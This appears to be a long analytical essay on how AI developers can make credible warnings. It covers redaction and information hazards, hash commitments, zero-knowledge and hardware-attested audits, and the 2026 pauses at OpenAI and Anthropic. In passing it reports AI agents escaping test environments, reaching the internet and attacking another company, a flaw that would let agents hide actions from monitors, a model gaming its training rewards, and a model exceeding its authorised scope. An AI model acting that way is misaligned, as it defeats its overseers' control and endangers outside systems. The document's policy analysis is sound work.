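Some of the evidence could do harm if published, which is a problem for Cotra's case for publishing the evidence itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such hazards into types in *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in the general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many available facts is worth pursuing.

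A developer can often deal with a data hazard by leaving out the details. For example, it can report that its model wrote a working attack on a web browser without publishing the attack. Idea hazards are harder to deal with because the warning itself often reveals the idea. If a developer announces that AI has doubled the speed of its research, every rival learns that this is possible. Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

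### What a redaction can hide

A developer might black out a passage for at least five reasons, which call for different treatment.

| Reason for withholding | Example | Who could still read it | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps attackers | A working attack on an unpatched program | The program's maintainers and a state testing institute | When most users have installed the fix; for a pathogen, perhaps never |
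| It helps rivals go faster | A training method that doubles the pace of research | An evaluator or regulator bound to secrecy | When rivals have found the method themselves |
| It is commercially valuable | The cost of a training run | The same evaluator or regulator | Often within a year or two |
| It exposes the company's security | The layout of the network that stores the models | A few security specialists | When the company has rebuilt the network |
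| It spoils the test | The questions in an evaluation | Other testers, but nobody who trains models | When the testers retire the questions |

One passage can fall into several rows, as the cuts to METR's report on Anthropic did. Commercial value and rivals' speed are the easiest to confuse, but they differ in who gets hurt. If a rival learns what a training run cost, only the developer suffers, by losing some bargaining power, whereas a rival that learns how to train dangerous models twice as fast may put everyone in more danger.

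Bostrom's list also includes information that hurts only the people it concerns, which he called an embarrassment hazard. Companies have plenty of this, such as a botched test or an employee's warning that managers ignored. A reader can't tell whether a redaction hides an ignored warning or the sequence of a pathogen. A developer that calls a passage hazardous should therefore say whom it would harm.

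Readers can sometimes judge a developer's claim that safety requires secrecy by the kind of information it withholds. A security blogger complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview contained no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Publishing such figures would give attackers little help. Anthropic later published many of them, but until then a sceptic could reasonably suspect that they were unimpressive.

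### Showing more to fewer people

A developer can release its evidence in tiers. The public gets a summary with the conclusions, the methods and the number of tests. Cleared readers, who have signed secrecy agreements and work for an evaluator or a government, see most of the evidence. A very small group can read the full file, perhaps only on the company's premises.

Cleared readers can tell everyone else whether the summary is fair, so the public doesn't have to rely on the company alone, though it still has to trust the cleared reader. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reported no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence in its February risk report, even though METR found the argument inadequate.

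A company can abuse the arrangement by moving embarrassing material into the restricted tiers. It can also show a critic something in confidence, after which the critic may be afraid to discuss the subject. A redaction log makes the first kind of abuse easier to notice. It lists each cut's length, the reason for it, who approved it and when it will be reviewed. If the log gives "helps attackers" as the reason for four cuts and "commercially valuable" for sixty, readers can tell that the company made most of the cuts for commercial reasons.

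American courts have a similar method for handling government secrets. Since an appeals court decided *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973, agencies that fight a freedom-of-information request in court have generally had to list what they are withholding and give a legal ground for each item. If the list isn't enough to decide the case, a judge can read the disputed pages in private.

The private reading matters because a company can log a false reason for secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The air force refused, citing military secrecy, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, the families found that it described poor maintenance but not the secret equipment on board. A later court declined to call this fraud,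 but a judge who had read the report in 1953 could at least have asked why it was secret.

An AI developer would need an arbiter with the same power to read the redacted passages and overrule the company. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but its objections aren't binding. A state testing institute could do the job, but governments have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, so a retired judge with technical advisers might be more even-handed. The arbiter should also set an expiry date for each redaction, since most of the reasons in the table stop applying over time.

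### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Virologists had a similar dispute over H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In 2011 a team under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

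In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Researchers with a good reason to see the full papers would get them separately. This tiered release required a system for restricted access, which didn't exist yet. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, stop recipients from passing the details on, and reconcile the scheme with laws on exports and freedom of information. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly and favoured full publication after a delay.

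At the end of March the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It supported publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board also heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

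The episode suggests that developers and governments should choose cleared readers and an arbiter before they need them. It also illustrates how much an arbiter depends on the people whose work it judges, since the board changed its view partly because Fouchier explained his results better. Fouchier had already described his experiment at a conference in Malta in September 2011, long before the vote, so the board could protect only the details.

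The virologists' incentives, however, differed from an AI developer's. They wanted to publish, and outsiders asked them to withhold details. A developer issuing a warning usually removes details itself, so its arbiter would more often have to argue for disclosure.

### Hash commitments

A developer that has to keep a document secret for now can still prevent itself from rewriting it later. It does this with a hash commitment, which takes four steps:

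1. The developer writes the document, for example "Model X completed the attack in eight of ten runs", and attaches a long random value.
2. It puts both through a hash function such as SHA-3. The function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code.
3. It publishes the code where others will keep copies.
4. Later it publishes the document and the random value. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the code matches.

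The random value prevents rivals from guessing the document. If a rival knows that the document gives a score out of ten in a standard sentence, there are only eleven possible documents. The rival could hash all eleven in a fraction of a second and see which code matches. With a random value of 256 bits, the rival would also have to guess which of about 10^77 possible values was used.

The developer can't cheat by preparing an alarming document and a reassuring one with the same hash code. With the 224-bit version of SHA-3, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

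A commitment therefore proves that a document existed by the time the code appeared and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the document is true or even about the right subject. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 such codes on 7 April for software flaws and attacks that they couldn't yet describe, and noted in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Their explanation of the codes doesn't mention a random value. Omitting one probably matters little for a full technical report, whose exact wording nobody could guess, but it would matter a great deal for a one-line test result.

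### What happened to Anthropic's 15 commitments

The 15 files covered two attacks on web browsers, six reports or attacks that let an ordinary user take over a computer, three flaws in cryptography software, and four others, including a way past a phone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

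Several of these flaws now appear to be public. Carlini and colleagues described an unpatched flaw in an unnamed program for running virtual machines. The flaw let a malicious guest machine write to its host's memory. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed the same kind of flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine program, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard now lists it among the flaws the company found. The dashboard also lists a flaw that lets ordinary users take over the FreeBSD operating system and two similar flaws in Linux. Of the 15 files, two concerned FreeBSD and four concerned Linux.

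The match is less clear for the cryptography software. Anthropic said in April that one of the three reports concerned a certificate-check bypass that had become public that morning. The dashboard lists a complete bypass of certificate checks in the Botan library and a way to forge certificates in the wolfSSL library, and Anthropic could have meant either. The other files are even harder to trace, partly because the dashboard covers only open-source software.

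These matches are guesses, which a hash commitment is supposed to make unnecessary. To open a commitment, Anthropic has to publish the exact file, so that anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published code. The April post still shows all 15 codes, and its only edit note, from 9 April, concerns the list of authors, so none of the 15 appears to have been opened there. The dashboard can't be used to check the April codes, because it uses a longer version of SHA-3 and hashes a different record of each flaw, so its codes would differ even for the same flaw.

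Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic is late, because the 135 days start when the company reports a flaw, and it didn't publish the dates of its reports. For anything reported by 7 April, the period ended by 20 August. A promise to open each file by a fixed calendar date would have let outsiders hold the company to it.

### Opening only the successful predictions

Commitments can also mislead when the developer chooses which ones to open. Suppose a developer publishes 100 codes, each hiding a different prediction about what its next model will do, and later opens only the 15 that came true. If each prediction had a 15% chance of coming true by luck, a developer with no insight would get at least 15 right slightly more than half the time. The opened documents are therefore almost worthless as evidence, even though they are genuine.

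A dishonest developer could even guarantee a correct prediction. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so it could make a separate commitment to each set and later open only the one that proved right. Readers who saw only that one would think the developer had remarkable foresight.

The remedy is to disclose the total number of commitments. Anthropic did this reasonably well with its 15 commitments, because it listed them together and promised to open them all, so readers can count the ones still closed. Its dashboard applies the same idea on a larger scale, with a ledger of 7,349 codes on 2 November. Each entry starts with only a code and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after telling the maintainer, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a code and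 marks withdrawn entries instead.

The ledger still has two gaps. The date beside each code comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company computed the code, so an outsider who wants proof of timing has to rely on copies of the page that other people saved. The ledger also covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic can't quietly drop an entry that turns out badly, but it can choose which of the 37,966 candidate flaws counted on the same dashboard to enter.

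Before testing a new model, a developer could commit to a numbered list of every test it plans to run and the score that would count as dangerous on each. It would then have to disclose the whole list, including reassuring results, so that it couldn't report only the alarming ones. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

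Hash commitments only postpone disclosure, but a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement is true without ever disclosing the facts behind it.

In arms control, for example, an inspector needs to know that an object presented for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, but the host country must keep the design secret. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the object and into a bank of detectors that count them. The counts would normally form an image of the warhead's interior, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that image. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, which reveals nothing about the design. If someone has removed or replaced material inside the object,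 the totals differ.

The host might load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspector waits until the host has loaded them, then chooses at random which bank of detectors goes behind the object under test and which goes behind a reference warhead that both sides accept. A bank loaded to suit the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where its totals would be wrong. After ten rounds, a cheating host has about one chance in a thousand of going undetected.

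For an AI model, the secret is its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and writes out the model's calculation as a set of equations. It then combines these into polynomials, formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two of the polynomials are identical if the developer did the calculation correctly and differ if any step was wrong. The checker compares them at one point picked at random. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so with a degree of one million and 2^128 points to choose from, a false calculation would pass less than once in 10^32 attempts. Random numbers mask the values that the checker sees, so those values don't reveal the weights.

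In practice, the developer derives the random point by hashing the earlier steps of the proof, and it can't steer the result towards a convenient value. Nobody has to send the point, so the developer can attach a finished proof to the model's reply. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) used this method to build a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek whose calculations others can verify without seeing the parameters.

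Tobin South and colleagues applied the idea to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In their scheme, a developer runs a model with secret weights on a public set of questions and bundles the proofs into a certificate of the model's score. Users can later check that a reply came from the same weights. The models they tested were tiny compared with frontier models, and the computation required was the main obstacle to using larger ones. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running the model.

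### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic reduced that cost considerably in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, which introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Its researchers built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported these measurements:

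| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra work compared with just running the model | About 72 times the graphics-processor time, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

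A company could hardly pay 72 times as much to serve every customer, but an evaluation involves far fewer requests. At these speeds, one graphics processor could generate the proofs for a test of 1,000 questions, each filling the 1,024-token limit, in under three hours. The proofs would come to about 19 GB, and a government or rival could check them all in under five hours on an ordinary server.

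Earlier systems were much slower than FlashProve. According to Anthropic's comparison, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve would need about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports similar speeds on a different model, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmarks as of 12 August. Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so others can check its figures. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, proposed an approach that needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation, but it provides less certainty.

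FlashProve is still far from proving the claims that matter most in a warning. Its 1,024-token limit rules out tasks such as breaking into a network, which can take millions of tokens. In such a task the model also uses tools and reacts to other computers, which a proof of the model's calculation wouldn't cover. An outsider would have to run those computers or find another way to check that the developer hadn't made the target unusually weak.

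The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one people use. FlashProve works with whole-number arithmetic and always picks the model's highest-scoring next token, while developers normally use less exact arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, none matched its first choice at every position. A developer could avoid the mismatch by running the evaluation on the whole-number version from the start, but it would then have to convince people that the version they use is equally dangerous.

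FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, the network's overall design. Anthropic would therefore have to reveal its architecture, which it withholds even from METR's embedded evaluators, to use FlashProve on its own models. An observer who timed the proofs might also learn something about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address. Infobae reports that FlashProve works only with models that activate just part of the network for each token, as Llama 4 Maverick does.

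Checking the software is also a problem. The team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, to prove that the protocol is sound, and also used it to write a slow verifier. The fast verifier people would normally use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test. Help Net Security reported that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Cryptographers will need time to look for errors before a government should rely on the software.

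The nearest practical use is a simpler one, letting an evaluator confirm that the model it tested is the one the public is using. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, judged this technically feasible and commercially useful, since it would also help a developer notice if an insider had tampered with its model. Anthropic hasn't announced any plans to add FlashProve to its products.

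### Audits inside sealed hardware

A much faster method relies on a special processor instead of mathematics. Many modern chips can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge used such an area to run safety tests for two parties that don't trust each other. (Their work has no connection with the company Attestable.)

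The developer and the auditor first agree on the testing program, which both can inspect. The developer then submits its model and the auditor submits its questions, both encrypted. The chip decrypts them only inside the sealed area, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the program, the model and the questions. This hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, which addresses two of the reasons for secrecy. Schnabl and colleagues ran standard tests this way on Meta's Llama 3.1.

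The slowdown is usually modest, so the method could handle the long tasks that FlashProve can't. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic studied how the same kind of hardware could protect its weights and its users' data.

The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip, and a government might doubt one made in a rival country. noze also notes that the manufacturer's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recover the keys that sign the hardware's attestations. Someone with those keys could forge a result. A developer that keeps the machine in its own data centre has the physical access this attack requires,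 so the audit would be more convincing on hardware in a building that the auditor or a neutral party controls.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Proving a test result doesn't help if the test is a poor measure of danger. A developer might prove that its model answered 90% of a set of virology questions correctly, but this wouldn't establish that the model helps anyone make a pathogen, because laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

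The developer could also have produced the danger deliberately. It could train a model to threaten its users, then prove that the model answered a question with a threat. Or it could try hundreds of prompts and publish a proof for the worst reply. An outsider can limit this by requiring the developer to commit to the weights of a model it has already deployed before an evaluator chooses the questions. The developer can then no longer tailor the model to the questions or keep only the prompts that worked. The evaluator still needs training records to know whether the dangerous behaviour arose by accident.

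These methods also cannot establish that no other model exists. Glaser and colleagues' inspector has the same difficulty, because checking every warhead a country presents doesn't reveal one hidden in a tunnel. This limit matters less when a developer is warning of danger than when it is offering reassurance. A developer that says it has built a dangerous model only has to prove something about that model. If it says that it has stopped training, or that it has nothing more dangerous than the model it has shown, its claim covers every computer it could use. Outsiders would have to check that claim by looking at its chips, electricity and staff.

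## Slowing down first, and showing that the slowdown is real

A developer that pauses its own work gives stronger evidence of danger than a warning alone, as long as outsiders can see what the developer is giving up and it would lose more by pausing if the danger weren't real. But companies also stop work to repair a security hole, avoid lawsuits, attract attention or improve a product that isn't good enough yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026, and outsiders could attribute each pause to at least one of these other reasons.

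### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, sorted costly signals about AI into four types. Two are Fearon's tied hands, such as a public commitment to test every model, and sunk costs, such as the price of building a testing facility. The other two are:

- Installment costs fall due later, such as the continuing cost of letting outsiders check how a company uses its chips.
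- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back depending on what it does next. For example, making a model easier to interpret is expensive but may eventually make it a better product.

One of CSET's examples was the first version of Claude. Anthropic had Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until a similarly capable product was on the market. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought the delay had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It contrasted this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which carefully described the model's risks but did less for OpenAI's reputation because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to rush to catch up.

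Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is a large loss in hindsight, but hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less. A sacrifice is evidence of a developer's beliefs only to the extent that the developer expected the loss. Few outsiders also knew at the time that Anthropic had something to delay.

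*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two further problems that also apply to companies. First, a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the sender could gain once it has far more capable AI. A company that gives up a month of progress in 2026 hasn't shown that it would give up a decisive lead later. Second, the sender's leaders may leave or come to want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give them new owners to satisfy.

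### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version because it worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages during the year and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, publicly argued for withholding the model, and that Dario Amodei led the research team that built it. Both later helped found Anthropic, so the company's critics still have a reason to bring up the GPT-2 decision.

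Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, recalled that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 "felt like theater" because the company had nothing at stake and the model turned out to be fine. OpenAI did have little at stake, since it had no commercial product then, and withholding the model brought it a lot of publicity. A company that saw no danger might have done the same.

The full release is weaker evidence of bad faith than people often assume. A staged release is supposed to end with the full model if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI described a possible danger, waited nine months and found little sign of it. A cautious company should release the model at that point. Still, those who remembered the alarm and the harmless result had good reason to discount the next alarm from the same people.

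Bau found Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public much more persuasive, because this time a company had trained its most powerful model and then declined to sell it widely. In a public reply to a critic, reproduced by Zvi, Amodei said Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber attacks. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

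Amodei has an obvious reason to make the sacrifice sound large, though a delay of about four months would be expensive for any company in this market. Some of that cost may have been unavoidable, since a very large model is expensive to run and a company short of chips might have limited access anyway. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raised the cynic's question of why Anthropic released Claude Fable, a public model with cyber safeguards, if Mythos was so dangerous. One answer is that the safeguards made Fable safe enough to release. If so, the delay is evidence that Anthropic believed Mythos was dangerous without safeguards, which is a narrower claim than saying the whole industry must slow down.

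### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The table lists the main steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Developer and step | Duration | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, with the largest training run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products |
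| OpenAI, after an escape in September | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's own defences |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date reported | A public release planned for October | The rollout of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Start date not given; over by 31 August | External and, briefly, internal cyber tests of unreleased models | Other work on the models |
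| Anthropic, training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Lower-risk reinforcement learning |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the main source for the August pause. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It let the jobs resume one by one as it secured them. It separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI later acknowledged that this "did not halt all research".

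OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay probably cost more. But even if the August and September pauses had stopped all progress, OpenAI would have lost 25 days, about 7% of a year. It could also have used some of the idle chips for other work.

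The new monitoring may turn out to be the more expensive part. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. This is an installment cost in CSET's sense, and a company that privately thought the danger was slight would be tempted to stop paying it. That makes it quite a good signal, provided that someone outside the company can confirm the monitors are still running.

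The pause itself is weak evidence of danger. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. Any competent firm would stop similar work until it had fixed the security flaw, and carrying on would have looked reckless in court. In the worked example, a costly pause raised an official's belief in the danger from 10% to 57%, because a developer that faced no danger would pause only 5% of the time. If such a developer would pause 40% of the time after a break-in like this one, the pause would raise the official's belief from 10% to only about 14%.

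The slowdown of Astra, OpenAI's next model, is harder to explain as a repair, because Astra had no part in the attack and a test result triggered the delay before any accident with the model. On 7 August OpenAI said Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

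The delay was short, however, and OpenAI decided when to end it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was "critical" and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run four days earlier, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems during the pause. The agents escaped from their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they used and had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while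 hiding from its monitors.

The second escape is evidence that the problem was real, since it came only three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter rules. It also suggests the August pause was too short or focused on the wrong weaknesses. But again, a security failure is enough to explain why the company stopped.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. Until then, anyone relying on its September announcement could have believed the pause was still in force. The article also reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting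 its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is a more serious sacrifice than postponing a training run because it can cost sales immediately. But outsiders can't estimate the loss without knowing how much better the new model was than the one OpenAI was already selling. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company concerned only about product quality might have made the same decision. OpenAI can also still release the model, or an improved version, later.

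### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic was slower to announce a pause. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some testing and training after its models broke into outside systems.

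The halted cyber evaluations are weak evidence of whether Anthropic was willing to slow down. Stopping a dangerous test is sensible when the test environment leaks, but it doesn't by itself delay a model, and the company learns less about what the model can do.

Pausing some training environments is closer to a real slowdown. An environment is a set of tasks, with rewards, on which a model practises. Anthropic stopped using the higher-risk ones for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect escape attempts. It did not say how many there were or what share of its training they represented, so outsiders can't work out how much the pause slowed its work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, said the pause seemed smaller than OpenAI's two-week one.

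Anthropic's earlier measures may have cost it more. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If those engineers cost $600,000 a year each, three months of their time would cost about $22 million, not counting the value of the features they didn't build.

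These measures came before the July incidents, so Anthropic can't have taken them to recover from the bad publicity. But most of them would also make sense for a company that didn't fear catastrophe. Models that cheat in training tend to write worse code for customers, and a company with valuable models has to protect them from thieves. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of what it did.

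In the post, however, Anthropic admitted to several failures that a company interested only in its image might have left out. It had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

### Promises made before the evidence arrives

A pause is easier to interpret if the developer said beforehand what would cause it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would not release such a model, or even store it, until the developer could reliably stop people from extracting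 that advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on a promise like this. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than some testing. Such a promise also helps with the suspicion of self-serving alarm. A company that set its threshold in 2023 could not have chosen it to suit its commercial position in 2026. (*Coordinated Pausing* proposed a version in which one developer's discovery would make all of them pause.)

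The promise depends on the company's willingness to apply it. In 2024, as Karnofsky described it, OpenAI's framework graded a model after taking its safeguards into account, and barred further development of any model still graded "critical". In 2026 OpenAI classed Astra's capabilities as critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and went ahead. The two approaches may have much the same effect, but in both OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind's framework gave the company even more discretion by allowing it to add further protocols instead of pausing.

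A company can also rewrite the promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone when competitors are close behind. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic also blamed the lack of federal regulation. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace.

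TBPN Digest replied that Anthropic had emphasised safety while far from the frontier, then loosened its rules once it was competing directly with OpenAI and Google. It also thought it awkward that a company asking for regulation would weaken its own safeguards when the regulation failed to arrive. This second complaint is not entirely fair. Someone can support a higher tax without volunteering to pay it alone, but Anthropic had adopted its safeguards voluntarily and been given credit for doing so.

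An episode from about the same time gives Anthropic's argument some support. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours. The refusal lost Anthropic business but did not keep AI out of military use.

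The change still weakened the policy as a signal. A promise to pause is most convincing when the developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is when rivals are close. Version 3.0 removed the promise in those cases and kept it where Anthropic would lose least. It also showed outsiders that Anthropic could withdraw a commitment and face only criticism.

Anthropic said in February that it would not stop alone, so its position was consistent when Amodei asked in September for everyone to slow down. Its failure to stop first is therefore only weak evidence that it doubts its own warning.

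### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, challenged Anthropic's record after someone leaked a bill it had drafted for Congress. His list of actions that sit badly with the company's warnings included:

- compute deals worth $500 billion, a team designing its own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research;
- version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a weaker companion framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company;
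- a letter to Congress, later partly withdrawn, that blamed its models' hacking on misconfiguration and denied that it was evidence of misaligned goals;
- the draft bill itself, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei answered by listing actions that had been good for safety but had hurt Anthropic commercially. Besides the Mythos delay and the dispute with the Defense Department, he cited Anthropic's support for state regulation and for limits on chip exports to China, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its filters on biology questions, which are so strict that competitors use them to promote their own products. He regarded the chips, compute and research spending as ordinary business that predated the call to pace the frontier, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the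 letter and the bill better. Zvi agreed that Amodei's examples had been expensive, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act.

Many of the items on these lists have little to do with whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, so comparing the lists' lengths isn't very useful. The dispute with the Defense Department is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but the principle concerned weapons and surveillance. Refusing Chinese customers fits a belief that AI is strategically important, but many people who oppose a slowdown believe that too.

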